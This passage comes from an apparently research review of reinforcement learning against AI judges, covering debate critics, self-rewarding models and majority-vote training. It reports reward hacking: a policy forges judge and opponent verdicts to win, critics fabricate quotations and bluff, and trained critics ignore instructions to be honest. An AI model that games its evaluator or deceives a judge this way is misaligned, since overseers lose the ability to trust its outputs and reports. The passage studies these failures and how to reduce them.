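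s(1 − s) × (average score with the trait − average score without it) / β.

If 10% of outputs involve reasoning about the grader, those outputs score 0.2 higher on average than the rest, and β is 1, the share rises by 1.8 percentage points in one round. This formula is a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a simple simulation that rewarded only an action's hidden quality. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany quality and rarer when it tended to accompany its absence, and the equation tracked both changes closely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, so that researchers can test arguments about those pressures.

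Varied training may favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards could help on every task, while a trick for spreadsheet problems earns reward only on those problems. *Physics of RL* supports this with a toy model in which reward-seeking wins out if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

Self-play with a proposer and one frozen language model as judge would seem to favour reward-seeking too, because the tasks keep changing while the same judge scores them all. This is an inference from theory, since the o3 run wasn't self-play and nobody has yet shown the effect in a loop like Kuba and colleagues'.

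The effect may also depend on the model or on how it was trained. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no increase. This was one person's project during a training course, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained against a fixed judge will show the increase.

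## An opposing critic before a frozen judge

A language model that misses an error in a finished answer may still recognise it once somebody points it out. Debate training uses a second copy of the policy to point out errors. The judge's weights and instructions stay the same, but it reads an argument against the answer before giving a verdict.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two copies of a model answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which copy gave the most useful true information. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so the model can learn by self-play, as in Go.

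A debate can settle questions that the judge could not work out alone. Suppose one side claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Its counts for the two halves of the range must add up to 170, so at least one count is wrong, and the opponent points to a half with a wrong count. After ten halvings, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range up to a trillion needs about 40 halvings.

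Irving and colleagues show that, in a debate with perfect play, a suitable fast algorithm could judge any question in PSPACE correctly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only after an extremely long time. They also describe AlphaZero as a debate judged by the rules of Go. Each move is a claim, each reply is a counterargument, and even a beginner can count the score at the end.

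For honesty to win, however, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tested this with a judge that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the six pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three pixels. The true digit won 88.9% of the time. The players chose their pixels by search, so the experiment tested the game without training the players. The researchers trained the judge beforehand and kept it fixed, because training it alongside the players would have required the true answers that debate is meant to do without.

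The successful lies often presented a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the players could reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest player therefore couldn't show the judge the gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8. If the rules exclude the evidence against a lie, the lie can win even when it would otherwise be easy to refute.

The assumption can also fail when a judge holds a false belief that no argument shifts, or cannot follow a long technical dispute. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters who are far more persuasive than they are. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) quantifies the issue as debate error, the distance between a debate's outcome and the true answer.

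### How a critic changes the score

In the version that researchers have since trained most directly on mathematics, only one side gives an answer. A solver writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. Let J(y, c) be the judge's score for answer y after reading critique c. If the critic always finds the most damaging critique, the solver's reward for y is

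the minimum of J(y, c) over all critiques c.

The best policy is then to give the answer that holds up best under attack, which may differ from the answer that looks best on its own.

In the earlier three-answer example, the judge scored the correct answer 1 and a plausible error 1.5, and after ten rounds the policy was right only 1% of the time. If a good critique lowered the error's score to 0.5 and the correct answer's only to 0.9, with nothing else changed, the policy would be right 99% of the time after ten rounds, which more rounds without a critic can't achieve.

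However, if a bluff could lower the correct answer's score to 0.4, the wrong answer would still win. Debate therefore needs a critic that can find flaws and whose attacks lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, by enough to reverse any lead the wrong answers had.

The judge is fixed in the strict sense, because its input is the answer and the critique together. But the reward for a given answer changes as the critic improves, much as it does when a judge compares an answer with the current policy's other answers. The critic uses the policy's ability, which may exceed the judge's, to check answers, but it adds no facts that the policy lacked.

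### Training on competition mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on another model's verdicts. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout. The problems resembled AIME competition problems, and the researchers kept half of them for validation. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

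One policy played both solver and critic, under different instructions. Its private reasoning in each role was hidden from the judge and from the other role. The judge read the solution and the critique and gave eight independent verdicts. The solver earned r, the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − r, before penalties for bad formatting or for a critique that was too long. For example, if six verdicts favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25 before penalties.

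| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems (%) | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7 | Accuracy holds |
| True answers | 77.3 | Accuracy levels off |

At the peak, the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The 2.1-point gain is probably real but modest. It is based on comparing three runs without a critic to four with one, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent.

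The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop the judge-only run, so its 72.6% would be hard to obtain. With a critic, stopping late did little harm.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It fell steadily in the judge-only run but stayed stable for much longer when there was a critic.

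One problem shows how the judge-only policy earned its reward. A boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types from the top. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The policy answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive at any point in the afternoon or might already be done. After its answer, the policy added invented verdicts from the judge and from an opponent called Bob, who "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the solution. By the time the run was 30% complete, about 90% of responses contained such impersonations. Over the whole run, the judge's own replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

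With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts late in training, but it didn't impersonate the judge. In one example, the solver looked for the smallest value of an expression and used a number that the variables could never produce. The critic identified this mistake in a short paragraph, and the judge ruled against the solution. In another, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

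Slower training could explain some of the stability, because it would delay exploitation. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A judge-only run at the same learning rate would help to separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic. However, slower training doesn't obviously explain why the solver stopped impersonating the judge.

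Simpler changes to the judge's evidence didn't help. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation than showing it one. When solutions were written in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster. Frozen critics did no better than no critic, so the critic apparently has to train along with the solver to help.

Such joint training can cycle, as self-play in games sometimes does. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues paired solvers with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Both roles improved at first and levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear cycles. But the paired versions were only 5% of the run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

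### A policy can overtake its judge

When Kenton and colleagues had the judge solve the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below that level and, even without a critic, reached 72.6% before its accuracy declined. A fixed judge therefore doesn't limit a policy to the judge's own skill at solving problems.

This fits the earlier condition that accuracy rises as long as right answers outscore wrong ones on average. Suppose the judge can't solve a problem but accepts 70% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. If no wrong solution scores higher than a correct one, the policy can still end up solving the problem every time.

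The result is weaker evidence of how much the policy learned from the judge. The policy was the stronger model, and training on true answers also quickly made it outperform the judge, so it probably had much of the ability already. Without a control that used random rewards, we can't tell how much of the early gain depended on the verdicts being informative.

The judge's weaknesses were also easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, performance on new problems fell much more for policies trained on true answers than the judge's reward did for policies trained only on the judge. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some. This would explain how a policy can overtake its judge early in training and still spend the rest of training learning to exploit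 it.

### The critic exploits the judge too

The positive result depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same work, adds that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them.

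The solver's reward formula suggests why. If the critic can get any answer rejected, right and wrong solutions both score close to zero, and the solver has almost nothing to learn from. That would explain a lack of progress better than a collapse. Accuracy might collapse if the few solutions still accepted were accepted for reasons unrelated to mathematics, but this is a guess.

A word limit fixes the problem, but some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and the solver can make those without being penalized. Like the rule that let players reveal only inked pixels, the limit can keep decisive evidence from the judge.

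During training, the reward overrode the critic's instructions to be honest. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and warned it against misleading the judge. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution. Overriding the prompt could also help the designers. Solvers told to give convincing wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

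Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that an unfair critic is acceptable, because developers would use only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But they found critiques full of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution, and they regard this as a serious limitation.

The critic may bluff because honest persuasion is hard to learn. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the true answers to train the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

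A weaker judge made the bluffing worse. The researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. Replying didn't help with the ordinary judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tests debate on code, logic and mathematics without training the debaters, also found no benefit from rebuttals. These may help mainly when the judge can't check a critique for itself.

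### Why other experiments turned out differently

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic exploited the judge more. The debaters in that experiment were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. Over training, the critic learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or unproven, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with several turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

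Surprisingly, the solver's accuracy kept rising, and it rose further than with the weaker judge alone. This can happen as long as correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose that, after the critic's attacks, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It now rejects many more correct solutions than before, but a correct solution still receives six times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The judge–truth gap can even become negative while the policy improves.

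Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in the MATH dataset, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton's team used harder problems and let the model reason at length. This difference may explain why the accuracy curves differ, but it explains the critic's behaviour less well. Kenton's team also saw the critic dominate until they limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer, whereas 768 tokens leaves room for several hundred words. The judge's strength probably also mattered. When Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the same trend appeared more slowly. They ran each version only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

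*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages of it that they quoted. The researchers first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts, then kept it fixed while they used DPO to train the debaters to win.

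Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although nobody rewarded the debaters for helping it. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain. Arnesen and colleagues also tested intermediate arrangements, which show where the advantage of debate came from:

| What the judge read | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68 |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
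| Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Most of the gain came from showing the judge both sides. Replies contributed little, and single-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other, were as accurate as two-turn debates. The experiment therefore supports giving the judge competing evidence, but only weakly supports the idea that refutation exposes lies.

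The results did suggest that an opponent discourages tricks specific to one judge. Debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training, while the model without an opponent quoted less and repeated itself. The debaters' win rates under a second judge, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the judge they had trained against. Without an opponent, the correlation was 0.51.

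The experiment showed that a judge could choose better between answers that somebody else had picked. Because the debaters had assigned sides, it couldn't show whether debate makes a model give better answers. The mathematics experiments measured the solver's own accuracy, which is closer to a test of whether the policy gains ability. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge with long, tangled arguments, a possibility their two-turn debates couldn't test.

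### Letting an outside checker settle the dispute

When a dispute is about facts or code, a checker can settle it, so the critic doesn't have to persuade anybody. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic named one specific thing that was probably wrong with an answer, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program would fail. An external checker then tested that claim, so capital letters and invented quotations could not help the critic. The critic earned 1 and the answer 0 if the error was real, and the rewards were reversed if it wasn't.

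An opposing critic also saves work. An answer that passes the hardest test will pass all the others, so the critic only needs to find that one. With such a critic, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 65.3% to 88.9% in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

The critic had to keep learning here too. In the programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. In a biography test with a smaller Qwen3 model, precision was slightly higher after training against a frozen critic (82.5%) than against a changing one (81.7%). But the model trained against the frozen critic achieved this by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts,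 down from 19.6 before training, while training against the changing critic raised the average to 21.6.

These results depend on the checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, precision dropped slightly below its starting level. The biography test was also only partly held out. It used new people, but the same procedure checked facts during training and scored the final biographies, so any systematic errors in it would have carried over. The programming results are more independent because they come from public benchmarks. Training on 2,000 problems raised the average score across several of these benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 for one Qwen model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another.

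## A model that judges its own answers

A model that grades its own answers needs no second model, but every update to the policy also changes the judge. Even if the grading instructions stay fixed, the same answer may score 4 in one round and 5 in the next. A changing judge could help if the model gets better at judging as it gets better at answering, but errors in judging could also grow from round to round.

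### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, saw the frozen reward model as a bottleneck because it can't improve while the policy trains. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on seed data from the Open Assistant project, made up of 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had.

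In each round, a fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat wrote new instructions. The model in training wrote four answers to each instruction and graded every answer three times. DPO then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest, and the updated model started the next round.

The rubric never changed. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. None of the five criteria explicitly requires the answer to be correct.

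| Measure | Seed model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Science questions, ARC-Challenge (%) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Exam questions, MMLU (%) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

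The final model beat Claude 2 and Gemini Pro on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of the time, an impressive result for so little human data. But its answers had become 2.3 times as long, and language models used as judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that later versions had a larger advantage over a model trained only on the seed answers. This supports the claim that the model improved, though people can also be swayed by length.

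The model made no such progress on the benchmarks with answer keys. Over the two rounds, its scores fell on four of the five in the main comparison and stayed the same on the fifth, MMLU. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as mostly maintained and point out that the training instructions had little to do with these tests. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

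The model got slightly better at judging without any new grading examples, gaining 3 points in two rounds, but most of its skill came from people. The seed examples of grading had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The wording of the rubric mattered even more. Without those examples, switching to a different five-point rubric lowered agreement from 65.1% of pairs to 26.6%.

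The researchers also used an outside judge, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop. During each round, they saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with those of the previous copy. A second judge can at least partly detect when true quality has peaked, which the first judge's own score can't do, as the three-answer example showed. These results therefore don't show what the loop would have done on its own.

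### Attempts to repair the judge

In the original method, the model gets no direct training in judging after the seed data. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds this training by giving the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a third role as meta-judge. The model writes 11 assessments of each answer. For each question, it takes the answer whose scores vary most, compares that answer's assessments in pairs, and picks the one it considers more accurate in each pair. DPO then trains the model on the best and worst assessments as well as the best and worst answers.

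The researchers also changed how they chose the winning and losing answers. They picked the shortest of the answers that scored close to the top as the winner, and the longest of those close to the bottom as the loser. This kept the average answer length at about 2,000 characters. They used the same rule in the comparison runs without a meta-judge.

| Rounds | Wins on AlpacaEval 2, without meta-judge (%) | Wins, with meta-judge (%) | Agreement with people, without meta-judge (%) | Agreement, with meta-judge (%) |
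|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

The win rates include a correction for length, so longer answers are less likely to explain them. The final win rate of 39.4% was slightly above the 38.8% that SPPO reached from the same starting model with an outside judge. With another outside judge, a reward model with 34 billion parameters, the win rate was only 24.6% after one round. A model's own verdicts can therefore be more useful than a separate judge's.

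The judge improved much less. Its agreement with human rankings peaked after two rounds and then returned to where it had started. The researchers suggest that the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test. The test also had only 190 prompts, so small differences in agreement are weak evidence of a real change.

The meta-judge deteriorated quickly, and nothing in the training loop checked its accuracy. When two assessments gave an answer different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the assessment listed first 48% of the time, then 88%. Meanwhile, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say the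 bias towards the first position hindered further improvement.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried to detect unreliable verdicts instead. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and graded poorly with a written rubric, so the score of an answer was how much likelier it had become since the start of training. After each round, the current model and the previous one both rank the same five answers. Let C be the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, averaged over all questions. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on seven of them, the share is 0.7. Training then minimises

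C × (DPO loss on the preferred order) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss on the reverse order).

When C is close to 1, this is almost ordinary DPO. When C is 0.5, the two terms have equal weight and the model learns no preference.

With Llama 3, average accuracy on five benchmarks changed as follows:

| Method | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding (%) | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
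| CREAM (%) | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

Plain self-rewarding helped for one round and then did increasing damage. CREAM improved the model for three rounds and lost only about a point afterwards. These benchmarks have answer keys, so their results are stronger evidence than GPT-4's verdicts. The results also show that two rounds, the number in the original experiment, reveal little about a longer run.

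Under plain self-rewarding, successive versions of the model agreed on 39% and then 46% of pairs, both worse than chance. With CREAM, they agreed on 73% and then 92%. But agreement between two versions can't reveal an error that both make. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on the weaker Llama 2, which started with a score of 49.4%. After two rounds, CREAM raised the score to 50.5%, while an outside reward model, helped by the correct answers, raised it to 59.4%. With Llama 3, CREAM did slightly better than the outside reward model. Consistency seems to be a useful guide mainly for a model that is already right most of the time.

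### When errors in judging grow

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how reliable a self-judging model has to be. They trained models on questions about safety and used GPT-5 as the reference for both the answers and the verdicts. Two of their ordinary runs began with almost the same quality of answers:

| Model | Verdicts that matched GPT-5's, before (%) | After three rounds (%) | Answer quality, before (%) | After three rounds (%) |
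|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.8 | 44.4 | 88.6 | 45.4 |

The two models differ in more than their judging, so the researchers also varied the reliability of a single model. They flipped some of the 8-billion-parameter model's verdicts until 72.1% matched GPT-5's. After the same first update, one version kept judging itself and the other used a frozen judge. By the third round, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points with self-judging and 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When only 17.0% of the initial verdicts matched, it fell by a further 48.8 points with self-judging and 6.0 points with the frozen judge.

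This qualifies the argument that a frozen judge is a bottleneck. Freezing the judge prevents it from learning, but also prevents bad updates from making it worse. The experiment doesn't show that a frozen judge would stay safe over a longer training run, since the policy would have more time to find errors to exploit. GPT-5 is also a language model, so Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with a stronger judge rather than correctness.

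### What the convergence theorem proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the successes. Its theorem covers a simplified loop without a rubric, which scores each response by the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Sharpening uses the same kind of score, but in this loop the judge updates every round.

In the ideal case, the earlier endpoint formula gives

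π_(t+1)(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 1, each round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them, so after T rounds the starting probabilities have been raised to the power 2^T. If the judge stayed frozen at the starting model while the reference model updated, the power would be only 1 + T. Updating the judge therefore concentrates probability much faster, but still on the response that was most likely at the start, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order.

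Real training has only a limited number of samples, n, in each round. Fu and colleagues bound the share of questions on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

κ₀ is the average over questions of 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting model gives its top response, so κ₀ is large when these probabilities are low. The constant c is the smallest probability that the model gives its top response on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that c and γ are above zero, that the network can represent the ideal policy, and that the penalty weight β is small.

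Four times as many samples would halve this bound. The bound depends on the starting model only through κ₀, in a term that shrinks with every round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor start, which a single round can't do in the worst case.

The definition of c makes that conclusion much weaker than it sounds. Since c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the fading term is never larger than the permanent one. Extra rounds can therefore cut the bound by at most half. If c is 0.01 and n is 10,000, the sum in brackets is at most 20 after one round and at most 10.9 after three. A starting model with very low confidence would have a tiny c, so the permanent term would be large as well. The theorem also assumes that confidence never collapses during training, which is part of what one would want it to prove.

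More importantly, as with sharpening, success here means that the model becomes confident in its answers, whether or not they are right. The small Qwen model that ended up answering "1" to almost every question would count as a success. In the ideal case, the loop makes a model correct on a question only if the starting model's most likely response was already correct.

That condition can fail even when the model is usually right. Suppose 60% of its responses reach the right answer through 600 different derivations, each with a probability of 0.1%, while one short wrong reply has a probability of 2%. The wrong reply ranks first because it is the most likely single response.

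### Majority votes

A majority vote avoids this problem by counting final answers, regardless of how the model reached them. In the example above, the right answer would win easily. But a vote still fails when the most common answer is wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times. Eight responses give the same wrong answer, seven give the right one, and five give a different wrong answer. The vote gives the eight a reward of 1 and the other twelve a reward of 0, so training makes the seven correct responses less likely.

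The table continues this example in the ideal case, with β = 1 and each round starting from the previous round's policy. For comparison, the last two columns use the model's own log-probability as the score.

| Rounds | Vote: leading wrong answer (%) | Vote: right answer (%) | Own probability: leading wrong answer (%) | Own probability: right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 40 | 35 |
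| 1 | 64 | 21 | 46 | 36 |
| 2 | 83 | 10 | 58 | 34 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 | 73 | 25 |
| 4 | 97 | 2 | 89 | 11 |

The wrong answer initially led by one vote. If one of the eight wrong responses had been right, the right answer would have won by eight votes to seven and spread. Practice on other questions could also reverse the lead early on. After a few rounds, the leading answer is so common that a reversal is unlikely.

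The same process helps on questions where the right answer is already the model's most common one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 55% of the time on 60 questions out of 100, and 35% of the time on the other 40, where a wrong answer is more common. Its average accuracy starts at 47%. If training on each question didn't affect the others, accuracy would rise towards 60% and stay there, because the model would end up always right on the first group and always wrong on the second.

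This calculation explains an early gain and a ceiling, but not a collapse. For accuracy to fall below its starting level, training on some questions has to make the answers to others worse. That can happen when the model learns a habit that makes its votes more unanimous on every question, such as always giving the same number. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) reports that training on majority votes improved a model's performance at first, but that its performance then collapsed.

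R-Zero adds invented questions to this procedure. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes R-Zero as a proposer and a solver that develop together from scratch. The solver's majority answer becomes the label, and the proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match it. This keeps the questions challenging but also favours those on which the vote is unreliable. R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined, as one would expect if the labels got worse as the questions got harder.

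### From judging to improving

Language models used as judges can also favour their own answers. Zhu and colleagues list this self-preference among the biases found in earlier studies, along with preferences for long answers and for answers in a particular position. A self-rewarding loop may be partly immune because it compares the model's answers only with each other, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out. The bias would do more harm in a loop where the judge also has to recognise when an outside example is better.

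Even accurate self-judgement may not be enough. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, play seven text-based games and predict the immediate reward for each move. The games' rules determined the true rewards, which the models didn't see. The models could learn only by rereading either their earlier games, with their own scores attached, or a summary of those games. After every three practice games, the researchers tested the models under stricter rules.

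Over 116,117 moves, the models' accuracy varied widely. They correctly predicted whether a move would earn a reward 88% of the time in Snake, but only 50% of the time in a chess puzzle about the positions of pieces. In the chess puzzle, the model wrongly expected a reward on 37% of moves. In some games, many moves earn nothing, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

More accurate judgements weren't followed by larger gains. The correlation between a model's judging accuracy in one block of practice games and its improvement on the next test was −0.01. Each test had only three games, so noise could have hidden a modest link. Another possible reason is that a model can identify a bad move without being able to find a better one.

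The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on its own play, keeping the moves it had scored highly and removing or correcting the rest. In Trust Evolution, a game about when to cooperate and when to cheat, the model's score rose from 0 to an average of 8.7 over 19 updates. In Minesweeper, Tetris and a number puzzle, its score stayed at 0. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and did not recover. Shi and colleagues suggest unreliable self-judgement as one possible cause, along with overfitting to the practice games and the stricter rules of the test.

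## Letting the judge change as well

If a fixed judge limits what self-play can achieve, training the judge along with the policy should raise the limit, but the judge needs something to learn from. Self-rewarding models learn from their own verdicts, which can make their errors worse. Newer systems instead train the judge using known answers, extra computation, or an assumption about which of two answers is better.

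### J-Zero

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, trained a proposer, a solver and a judge in turn. The proposer and solver started as the same language model, in most experiments Qwen3-4B-Base. The judge started as an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, which had already learned from a large collection of outside preferences. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer learns to write harder tasks, such as emails, plans and explanations. Its reward is one minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers, less a penalty for near-duplicates.
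2. The solver trains to raise its score on the tasks where the judge's scores for its answers vary most.
3. The judge trains on new pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better.

The judge stays frozen during the first two stages, and its scores are not used directly to label the pairs. In half of the pairs, the solver and the proposer answer the same task, and the solver's answer is labeled better because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into a few subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer is labeled better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. For example, the subtasks for a family trip to Paris covered flights, hotels, activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary.

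Chu and colleagues also ran a version with the judge frozen throughout:

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Self-play with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Self-play with a co-adapted judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The versions with a frozen judge and a changing judge improved at about the same rate for three rounds. The frozen-judge version then levelled off, while the other kept improving through round ten. The frozen-judge version still achieved 82% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so most of the improvement didn't depend on changing the judge.

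The co-adapted judge's advantage was 4.44 points on open-ended tasks but only 1.66 on checkable ones. The open-ended result is weaker evidence because other language models graded the answers, and they may favor some of the same qualities the judge does. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training, so neither set of tasks was fully held out.

They say the solver levelled off because it had become so good that the frozen judge could no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones. Their results with a smaller judge don't fit this very well. With a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge from the same series, the solver reached 19.58 on open-ended tasks, higher than with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge. Training the smaller judge raised the score further, to 22.33. Co-adaptation helped at both sizes, but a judge's size is a poor guide to where a solver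 will level off.

The gains were also much smaller for a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

### Are J-Zero's labels right?

To test the labels, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, Claude chose the solver's answer over the proposer's 88% of the time, but chose the combined answer over the single attempt only 21% of the time. The two kinds of pair were equally common, so only about 55% of the labels matched Claude's choices, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

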